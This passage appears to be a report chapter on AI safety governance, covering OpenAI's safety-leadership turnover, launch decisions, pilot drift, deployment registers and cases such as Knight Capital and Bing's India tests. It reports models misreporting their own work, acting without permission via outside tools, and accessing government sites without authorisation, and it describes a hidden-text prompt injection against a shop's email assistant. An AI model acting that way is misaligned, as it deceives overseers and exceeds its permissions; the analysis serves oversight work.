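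Fixed terms make turnover predictable. A chair who knows she will step down in February can spend January with her successor, which is impossible after a sudden dismissal. Rotation also keeps the company from depending on one veteran. However, it can quickly erode a committee's knowledge of its past decisions. If half of a ten-person committee were replaced at random each year, only two or three of the original members would remain after two years. Newer members would know why the committee had accepted a safeguard only if somebody had written down the reasons.

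OpenAI does plan to write them down. Under the 2025 framework, it documents the reports that the SAG receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also requires the company to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. The shop could likewise note that its €50 rule makes sense only while most orders cost less than €80. A new safety lead could then check in a few minutes whether that condition still holds.

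Short terms may also make members less willing to object, since someone who opposes a launch in November needs the same leadership to reappoint her in February. The 2025 framework doesn't name the members, so outsiders can't check whether those who object are more likely to lose their seats.

### Preparedness had three heads and a long gap

The head of safety systems had a wider job than the head of Preparedness, and under Johannes Heidecke the job included the preparedness evaluations. Some dates below are approximate because OpenAI did not announce every change when it happened.

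| Post | Holder | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 at the earliest | mid-July 2024 | about 9 at most |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | July 2024 | late March 2025 | 8 |
| Preparedness | No head; several teams shared the work | late March 2025 | February 2026 | 10–11 |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 | July 2026 | about 5 |
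| Preparedness | Subject leads under Saachi Jain | late July 2026 | in place on 18 August 2026 | – |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | before the end of 2024 | 2024 | unknown |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 | July 2026 | 20–24 |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head | July 2026 | in post on 28 September 2026 | more than 2 |

Mądry, an MIT professor, moved to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that OpenAI removed him from the Preparedness post less than a week before Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. According to Reuters (2024), a spokesperson presented the move as a bigger role in research, and Altman said that Candela and Weng would take over "in the meanwhile". Altman also called the change part of "unifying our safety work", in a post quoted by Verdict.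 The arrangement sounded temporary, but Mądry did not return to the post. A former senior employee told Obsolete that for a time Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it suggests that he had influence his successors would not automatically gain with the post.

Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Candela gave up the Preparedness post around 24 March 2025 and announced it three weeks later, describing himself as an intern on a team working on healthcare. He had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework, which OpenAI published on 15 April, so one of the people who best understood the changes had left the post before anyone had to apply the published version. He was still at the company, and a spokesperson said he would "probably" stay involved in some capacity.

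After that, several teams shared the work. OpenAI was advertising for a new head by late December, nine months after Candela had moved, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Scandinaro took the job in February 2026. The gap lasted ten to eleven months, which was longer than the tenure of any of the three heads and about a third of the 33 months from October 2023 to July 2026. Some senior oversight continued during the gap, because Heidecke was head of safety systems throughout and Agarwal's committee was making recommendations.

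Even so, employees could find it hard to tell who was responsible for what. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former employee wrote to Obsolete, adding that it was unclear whether OpenAI had kept its promises and who was working on them. The employee gave no dates, so the problem may have started well before the gap.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and gave subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the story. Both accounts describe different people in charge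 of different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Asking who writes the single assessment when a model is dangerous in two subjects at once would be a good way to find out.

The safety systems post was steadier. The Next Web wrote that Heidecke left after two years as its head. Weng had left only 20 months earlier, so he may have taken over before she left the company. Reports in July 2026 differed slightly about who took over his authority. The Next Web named Jain as interim head during a search for a permanent one, with the safety teams reporting to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role. By 18 August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the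 word "interim".

### The launches beside the changes

The rushed launches do not fall mainly in the periods when nobody held the post, which is when we would expect them if an empty or divided post made a company less careful.

| Date | Launch or decision | State of the posts | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Mądry heads Preparedness | Fits the preparedness tests into one week, then releases |
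| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Preparedness vacant for three weeks | Releases without a system card |
| June 2025 | Models near the High threshold for biology | Preparedness vacant | Strengthens safeguards |
| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Preparedness work divided; Jain recently appointed | Pauses some work, then releases |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | As above | Cancels the launch |

OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o while Mądry was in his job. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began and gave testers one week. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three anonymous sources. A representative of the Preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing was "squeezed".

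The team limited the damage. In April, the representative had foreseen the problem and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals, booked evaluators in different cities and warned the SAG that it would have little time. Arranging all this requires someone who knows the launch schedule weeks ahead and has access to senior managers. An interim head could do it, but a newcomer probably could not, and several people sharing the role would first have to agree on who should ask.

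OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said it would allow more time in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. By then both Mądry and Murati had left the jobs they held when the company made that commitment. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has shown that OpenAI forgot the promise because they left. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that talk of reduced testing was not very fair. According to the new framework, OpenAI was also releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, which is an innocent explanation for some of the change. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, but it can't replace a laboratory study that takes months.

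OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, about three weeks after Candela had moved. It published no system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A head of Preparedness might make a difference in a borderline case like this by arguing that an exception would set a bad example. But OpenAI had also released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing the safety report, in February, when Candela was still in the role. Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro either. Competition between the two companies would explain all three cases without any departure.

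OpenAI still added safeguards during the vacancy. In June 2025, three months into the vacancy, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and the company set out plans for more testing, outside experts and stricter security. This account comes from OpenAI's own *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but it counts against the idea that nobody was applying the framework.

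The same statement, dated 7 August 2026, is stronger evidence. It came four weeks after the news that Heidecke was leaving and about a week after the reported split of Preparedness. The night before the statement, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent. OpenAI gave the news first to Axios, which published it in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

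OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A rule like this is valuable when leaders change because staff can follow it without finding out who is in charge.

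OpenAI then decided that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold, but that new safeguards made a release acceptable. It published its evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests with prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers also set traps based on the attack on Hugging Face. Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after it first announced the concern.

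One detail is better explained by a weakened Preparedness post. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also planned to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, it paused part of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls, but it had not yet made the promised revision to the framework. The new controls may have been enough. But writing the Critical standard in advance was a natural job for the head of Preparedness, and OpenAI did not have one for ten or eleven of the sixteen months between April 2025 and August 2026. Even with a head in place, rapid progress in AI could have caught the company unprepared.

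On 28 September OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Jain told The Wall Street Journal the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain also said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont described the decision as a delay, whereas Zeff reported that OpenAI would drop the model and work on the safety of later ones.

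The decision was costly for a company that had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). It also shows that a recently appointed head, working under a research executive, can be part of a process that stops a launch. But it did not persuade everyone, and David Robinson announced his resignation from the safety team within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

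OpenAI was by then under several unusual pressures, any of which could have made it more cautious, whoever held the safety posts. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, and in September it disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation. Altman had joined other executives in calling for a slowdown, and the industry's leaders were due at the White House the next day.

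OpenAI rushed one launch while someone headed Preparedness and stopped another while the post was empty, so the company can be careful without a head of Preparedness. These launches can't show what harm the turnover did, because reporters or OpenAI chose which ones to write about, and nobody outside the company has seen the SAG's advice on the others. The models also differed. Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and test results that alarming might stop a launch under almost any leadership arrangement. An experienced lead probably matters most when the results are ambiguous, and those decisions rarely become public.

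### Leads who object to a launch

A lead can also influence a launch by arguing against it, even without a formal role in approving it. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, opposed a planned "adult mode" for sexual conversations with ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tech Brew, the company cited alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies.

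Some people suspect retaliation because of the timing, but the timing doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. The evidence that could, such as the complaint, the investigation and its start date, is not public. Whichever account is correct, the feature lost a senior opponent before its launch. Her objections could still affect the decision only if they were in writing or a colleague was willing to repeat them. Colleagues who suspected retaliation might well keep quiet, even if they were wrong. A company can reduce this risk by answering a lead's unresolved objections in writing before she leaves and having someone other than the feature's managers sign the answer.

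Microsoft, for example, had its Ethics and Society team's objections to Bing Image Creator in writing. The team helped product groups apply the company's principles for responsible AI. In a 2022 memo, it warned that the tool, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could harm artists by imitating their styles, and it suggested measures such as blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the product in test countries without adopting these proposals. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the team's last members, around seven people. The team once had about 30, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had already cut it.

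Microsoft launched that test before it closed the team, so the closure can't have caused the company to reject the advice. But the closure removed the group most likely to check, a year later, whether the predicted harm had occurred. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, but that office may not have staff who know a particular product's history.

### Safety inside research or outside it

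The effect of a departure also depends on the safety lead's position in the company. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's July 2026 merger put safety under a research lead for the second time in less than two years, with the aim of involving safety staff earlier.

The cases of GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra give this aim some support. The GPT-4o testers had one week before a fixed launch date. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's evaluators raised the alarm during development, four weeks before release, and the company had time to add safeguards. Testers who work with the researchers every day also keep that contact when their head leaves. A separate safety department may depend on its head for access to the models and to senior managers, and could lose that access while the post is vacant. Engineers may also never read its warnings.

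An executive in charge of both research and safety has to weigh releasing a model late against releasing an unsafe one, and she is usually judged on both. She can settle a serious disagreement between research and safety herself, whereas if they had separate bosses, it would go to the chief executive and there would probably be a record of it. An interim head of safety is in a weak position to take the disagreement further, because the executive who settles it may also influence who gets the permanent job.

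A company can keep its testers inside research and give somebody outside it the right to hold a release. OpenAI partly does this, since its board can reverse a launch decision, but the directors can use that power only if they hear about the problem in time. Under the 2023 framework, they were to receive the relevant documents and the Preparedness team's monthly report automatically. The 2025 version gives them "visibility into processes" and lets them demand reports. But they need to know what to ask for, and when the safety post is empty there may be nobody to tell them. Restoring the automatic report would take little effort, and it would reach the board no matter who held the post that month.

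## How companies lose track of which deployments are pilots

Rules for launch decisions only help if somebody notices that a launch is happening. At OpenAI and at the online shop, the review starts when a team asks to release something. A trial that gains a few users every week may never give anyone a reason to ask. The company can end up depending on a system approved only as an experiment, and once the people who remember the experiment have left, their colleagues may mistake the system for an ordinary product.

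### What should change between a test and production

Before a pilot comes an internal test, in which developers and their colleagues try the system on old or invented data. Between the pilot and production there may be a limited preview, often called a "beta", which is open to outside customers up to some maximum number. Companies draw the lines between these stages in different places, but a sensible arrangement for a firm like the shop would be:

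| | Internal test | Pilot | Limited preview | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The team and its testers | A named group, such as 20 support agents | Customers who sign up, up to a cap | Everyone the product is meant for |
| Approval | Product lead | Product lead and safety lead, until a fixed date | Release approval with written limits | Full launch decision |
| Monitoring | Testers read all the output | Users check each result before acting on it | Automatic checks, samples and a complaints address | Constant automatic checks, with somebody on call |
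| Support | The developers | One named contact | A few trained agents | The whole support department, with written instructions |
| Switching off | Anyone on the team can do it | Users go back to the old method | Customers get notice and keep the old service | A rehearsed shutdown with a substitute ready |

Monitoring is the easiest of these to lose. The email assistant was safe in its pilot partly because 20 people read every draft. If the shop sends 2,000 drafts a day, nobody will read them all, so automatic checks have to replace the readers. When a system gradually moves into production, people stop reviewing every output, but nobody has had a reason to build the checks.

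Switching the assistant off also gets harder at each stage. During the pilot, a shutdown would inconvenience 20 people. A year later, the shop may have cut its support staff because the assistant saves time, so a sudden shutdown would leave customers without replies.

Companies can also misjudge a system's limits at the earliest stage. In 2026, AI companies ran security tests that they wrongly believed were closed off from the internet.

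### How a pilot becomes production without a decision

Suppose the shop also pilots an AI tool that spots fraudulent returns. An analyst sets it up in one warehouse, where three clerks use it to choose which parcels to open. The pilot is due to end on 30 April.

On 1 May the tool still works, because the end date was in a project plan and not in the software. The clerks like it and keep using it. In June staff at two other warehouses ask for access, and the analyst gives it to them, since refusing would seem petty. Until August, clerks use the tool's fraud scores to decide which parcels to open. Then an engineer who is rebuilding the refund system finds the scores in a database and uses them to hold back suspicious refunds automatically.

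The analyst leaves in October. She was the only person who knew that the tool was trained on clothing returns and that nobody had tested it on electronics. When customers complain in December about missing refunds for headphones, her former colleagues see no reason to doubt the tool because three warehouses use it every day.

The drift was complete by August, so her departure did not cause it, but when she left the company lost the person most likely to recognise the problem. If she had left in March, there might have been nobody to end the pilot in April, and her absence would have been a cause from the start.

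A team may keep calling its product a pilot deliberately, not because it has forgotten the product's status, since a full launch review takes time and may end in a refusal. The US government's 2025 rules for its own use of AI, for example, let agencies exempt pilots from some minimum safeguards for high-impact systems if the pilot is limited in size and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. Such an exemption makes small experiments possible, but it also gives teams a reason to keep the label after the pilot has ended. Better records do little to prevent this when the team already knows the pilot is over.

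### The Bing tests in India

Microsoft's tests of a chatbot in its Bing search engine show how hard it can be to find out what a company was testing, and with whose permission. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020. The feature, code-named Sydney, ran on what Microsoft called "earlier models".

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had become rude. Mollman (2023) wrote in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that when the user threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled ones that other users received after Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023.

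The complaint did not reach the people who needed it. A support agent on the forum wrote that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked if it was about Bing. Microsoft had real users by then, but its support staff were apparently no better prepared than they would have been for an internal test. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases.

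The test also changed in substance at some point in 2022. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, and it had set up a joint safety board with Microsoft to review new models before public release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

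Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

It is unclear how much Altman knew. Madhyamam reports that nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. But *The Wall Street Journal* had published its own account in 2025, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary very critical of Altman, concludes from it that Altman allowed the test and did not tell the directors about the missing approval. Windows Central also reported the missing approval, but it relied on the same *Journal* article, so it isn't independent confirmation. If OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, somebody there must have known about the plan, though not necessarily Altman.

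The public first heard of the missing clearance in June 2024, from people who had left OpenAI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told *The New York Times*, in an article also carried by the NZ Herald, that he had heard about it from colleagues. He said the joint board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

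In 2026, after the *New Yorker* published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam. This contradicts Shaw's denial about the model. Microsoft did not confirm that the test lacked approval, so the question of clearance remains open.

Nobody has explained why the denial was wrong. Shaw may have known the truth, or may have relied on colleagues who did not. An innocent mistake would have been easy to make if Microsoft's records still described Sydney as it was in 2020. The code name, the country and the word "test" could all have stayed the same while a far more powerful model replaced the old one. This is a guess, because the records are not public, but the possibility is a good reason to treat a change of model as a new deployment, even when the name and users stay the same.

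The approving body was also changing. Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" suggests that the safety board did not yet have its later form in early 2023. By October 2023, Microsoft was describing a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed the most advanced models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. Staff who wanted to check the status of the India test in 2022 may have struggled to tell whose approval it needed.

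OpenAI's directors had similar trouble with later versions of GPT-4. According to thezvi's summary of the *Journal* account, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three enhancements to the model, and Helen Toner, one of the directors, had to check to discover that it had approved only one.

The Bing case shows that knowledge of a deployment's status can fail to pass between two companies, and between managers and directors at one of them. It doesn't show that turnover was the cause, since none of these accounts describes a departure that led Microsoft to skip the clearance or OpenAI's directors to miss it. If anything, departures helped bring the facts out, because Kokotajlo and Hilton spoke publicly after leaving.

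### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of software it had stopped using nine years earlier. Its trading system was automated but not AI in today's sense. The case is useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated it and set out the technical failure step by step in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

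Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to stock exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would not have stopped when an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

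In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Over several days, starting on 27 July, technicians copied the new code to the eight servers, but one technician missed a server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

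When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. The faulty code processed 212 parent orders and produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others.

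Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that could have warned them, each containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. To understand one, a reader would have needed to know what Power Peg was, and the company had last used it nine years earlier.

Staff tried to stop the losses by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made the losses worse because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. They also had to diagnose the problem while the router was still trading, because Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect it. Knight's main monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not the limits, so whoever was watching it had to know each limit from memory.

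Knight had already lost money by confusing a test with live operation. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to quote prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its checklist, among other changes to that system. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight did not ask whether similar errors could occur in its other systems.

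The SEC's order does not mention staff changes. The programmers who knew about Power Peg may have left by 2012, but the order contains no evidence that they had. The SEC blamed missing procedures, and said that either a simple second check of the servers or a new test of Power Peg in 2005 could have prevented the losses. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013).

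Both remedies would have worked even if no one remembered what happened in 2003. A technician comparing eight servers needs only a list of the servers and the code that belongs on each.

### An experimental tool that recruiters used

Amazon's experimental hiring tool is closer to an AI pilot that went too far. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a system that rated job applicants from one to five stars, based on ten years of the company's hiring decisions. Most of the people hired had been men, and the system learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes the case using earlier press reports.

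Amazon's recruiters reportedly looked at the experimental hiring tool's recommendations but did not rely on them alone, so the experiment played some part, however small, in a real hiring process. Amazon gave up on correcting the tool's bias and ended the project, but a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. No independent auditor examined the tool, and Amazon has not published a review of what happened, so outsiders do not know who was responsible for the version that remained.

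Neither Frimpong's account of Amazon nor the published accounts of Bing and Knight show that a system kept running because its owner had left. The fraud tool at the shop is an invented example of how this could happen. How often departures lead to this is unknown, and finding out would require internal records, because a company that has forgotten a system is unlikely to report it.

### When the law counts a test as use

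For some AI systems, EU law determines whether a deployment counts as a test, whatever the company calls it. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, "putting into service" an AI system means supplying it to a customer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose in the EU. The Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as putting the system into service if the company meets certain conditions.

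For a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, the main conditions outside an official testing scheme include the following:

- The company submits a test plan to the national authority, which has to approve it, and registers the test.
- The people taking part give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement.
- Staff can reverse or disregard what the system recommends.
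- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

Suppose a firm in Lyon tries out a tool like Amazon's on real applicants. If it has an approved plan and the applicants' consent, it is running a test. If it simply starts and calls the first three months a pilot, it has probably put a high-risk system into service on the first day. An approved test can also become unlawful later, for instance if the firm lets the six months pass without notifying the authority. If the only person who knew the deadline has left, the firm could move from lawful testing to unlawful use even though the software hasn't changed.

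These conditions don't apply to every pilot. The shop's email assistant would probably not be high-risk, so the shop could test it for a year without a plan approved by the authority. The conditions are still a useful model for a voluntary rule, since they give each test its own permission and end date and require a new explanation for any extension.

### What a deployment register records

A deployment register is a list of an organisation's AI systems that records each one's owner, stage, purpose and approvals. It helps most when each entry is specific enough for a stranger to see that it has gone out of date. The shop's entry for the fraud tool could look like this:

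| Field | Entry in March | Sign that the entry is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | The analyst; the warehouse manager | Either has left or changed jobs |
| Stage and end date | Pilot until 30 April | The tool is still running on 1 May |
| Purpose and limits | Helps clerks choose which returned clothes to inspect | Electronics appear in the logs |
| Users | Three clerks in one warehouse | A fourth account |
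| Model | Name and version | The supplier's invoice names another version |
| Approval | Link to the safety lead's signed note | The note covers an earlier version or fewer users |
| Connected systems | None | Another system requests the fraud scores |
| Switching off | Close three accounts and go back to random checks | Nobody has tried it since the last change |

Most of the signs in the last column don't depend on the analyst's memory. The shop's software can count accounts and compare dates, so it could alert the deputy on 1 May even if the analyst had left in March. But the software could not have detected that the tool had never encountered headphones, so the analyst had to write that limit down while she still worked there.

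The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that organisations have a way to inventory their AI systems, with resources that match their risk priorities. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests including items such as contact details for the people involved, incident response plans and links to the source code.

The framework also calls for procedures to retire AI systems without creating new risks. The playbook warns against deleting systems carelessly, since an investigator may later need them as evidence. Other systems may also depend on them. At the shop, switching off the fraud tool in November could also stop the refund system, which would be left waiting for the tool's scores.

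Frimpong argues that guidance of this kind focuses on systems in use and gives too little attention to the period after withdrawal, when organisations tend to treat the matter as closed. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, two years after the algorithm's last use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. A retired system may therefore still need an owner who can find its records and answer questions about its past decisions. For software like Power Peg, the entry should also show that somebody has removed the code.

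US federal agencies have to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget asked them to place each use in one of five stages: initiated, acquisition or development, implementation and assessment, operation and maintenance, or retired. There was no separate category for pilots, so an agency with a small trial on real cases had to decide whether it was still assessing the system or already operating it. The categories for 2025 were simpler, and one of them was for pilots:

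- *Pre-deployment* means that the agency is still developing or buying the system.
- *Pilot* means that it has deployed the system in a limited trial.
- *Deployed* means that the system is in active use for the agency's work.
- *Retired* means that the system was in the previous year's inventory but the agency has since stopped developing or using it.

If a public inventory has a category for pilots, anyone can compare two years' entries and ask why a trial still hasn't ended. But if an agency turns a pilot into a regular service just after submitting its yearly inventory, the public version will show the wrong stage for almost a year.

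### How accurate registers are

Auditors have found many gaps even in compulsory registers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Only five agencies gave complete information on every use they listed. The other 15 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, and some left out the system's stage. Two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

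The GAO found a similar problem at the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. The department had listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but one of them was not AI. Staff reviewed new entries before adding them but did not check whether the systems were AI.

These audits are better evidence of missing and wrong entries than of drift. The GAO did not measure how many systems listed as trials were in regular use, and it did not link the errors to turnover. The first audit also covers an early round of a new requirement, and agencies may have improved since.

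Incomplete records delayed Knight's review of its own risk controls. A rule for brokers that took effect in July 2011 required the company to keep a written description of those controls. Its compliance department started with a list of systems and some of the controls, then wrote a longer description that left out an important trading group. The desk that had quoted prices from test data in October 2011 did not appear in the document until July 2012. According to the SEC, staff had to spend considerable time finding and correcting these gaps before they could assess the controls. Their reviews never considered old code on the servers.

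### What quarterly checks can do

A small calculation shows how quickly a register can go wrong when owners leave. Imagine a company with 60 AI deployments. In a year 30% of them change stage, for instance from pilot to production, and at any time a quarter have no owner in post. If changes go unrecorded only where there is no owner, the register misses

60 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 4.5 changes a year.

All of these figures are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. Each deployment changes stage at most once a year, and the changes are spread evenly over the months. Owners who are in post always record a change, but nobody records it when the owner is absent. New owners don't correct old entries. A deployment without an owner is as likely to change stage as any other.

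Without checks, the errors build up to 4.5 after one year and could reach 9 after two. If somebody compares every entry with the facts once a quarter and corrects the mistakes, owners still fail to record 4.5 changes a year, but each error lasts six or seven weeks on average, half the time between checks. The register then contains 4.5 × 1.5/12 ≈ 0.6 wrong entries on an average day and about 1.1 just before a check.

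Real checks would miss some errors. If each check finds 80% of them, the average number of errors rises to about 0.8, and the number just before a check rises to about 1.4. Imperfect checks are still worthwhile, because if one check misses an error, the next one, three months later, will probably find it.

The last assumption is the least realistic. A pilot with nobody in charge may be more likely to drift, as the fraud tool might have done if the analyst had left in March. If deployments without an owner are twice as likely to change stage as the others, and the overall rate stays at 30%, 48% of them change in a year and 24% of the rest do. With 15 such deployments, the company would miss 15 × 0.48 = 7.2 changes a year instead of 4.5. The number could also be lower than 4.5 if the company's software blocks any change of stage without an owner's signature.

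Four rounds of checks a year would take 60 hours at 15 minutes per deployment. The easiest method is to email every owner and ask whether anything has changed, but 15 of the deployments, the ones that most need checking, have nobody to reply. The checker should also look at user accounts, invoices and connections between systems, and treat a missing reply as a sign that the deployment needs a new owner.

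Power Peg sat unused on Knight's servers for about nine years before the failure, so quarterly checks would have given the company some 35 chances to find it. They could not have stopped the failure once it began, because it took only 45 minutes.

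## How the reasons behind safeguards are forgotten

A deployment register can record a limit correctly without giving the reason for it. The shop's entry for the fraud tool restricts it to clothes because nobody tested it on electronics, but the entry doesn't say so. A newcomer may think the limit only reflects where the pilot began, and remove it. A rule tends to stay in force after people forget the reason for it, because software applies the rule every day but people need the reason only when they want to change the rule.

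### A filter added after an incident

In May, a customer of the online shop sends an email with a line of white text on a white background. The email assistant treats the hidden line as an instruction and puts a staff discount code in its reply. The safety lead and an engineer discuss the attack in a chat channel and find that the assistant follows hidden text in about a third of their trials, however they word the assistant's instructions. By evening the engineer has added a filter that sends every email with invisible text to a person. The explanation stays in the chat, and the code has only the comment "hold emails with hidden text".

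The engineer leaves in September and the safety lead in January, and the chat software deletes messages after a year. By the next summer the filter holds back 40 emails a day. Almost all are harmless emails from programs that use invisible text for formatting. Staff spend three minutes on each, or two hours a day, and nobody remembers an attack. The new product lead sees the time spent but no benefit, and removes the filter.

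The year without incidents was weak evidence, because it could mean either that the filter worked or that nobody needed it. She could have checked by repeating the original attack on a copy of the assistant with the filter switched off. That would have taken an afternoon, but she needed to know what the attack was.

A more cautious product lead might keep any rule she can't explain, but that is also risky. Suppose that in March the shop let the assistant read attached PDFs, which the filter doesn't check. Hidden instructions in an attached invoice now reach the assistant, while everyone believes the shop is protected because the filter still holds 40 emails a day.

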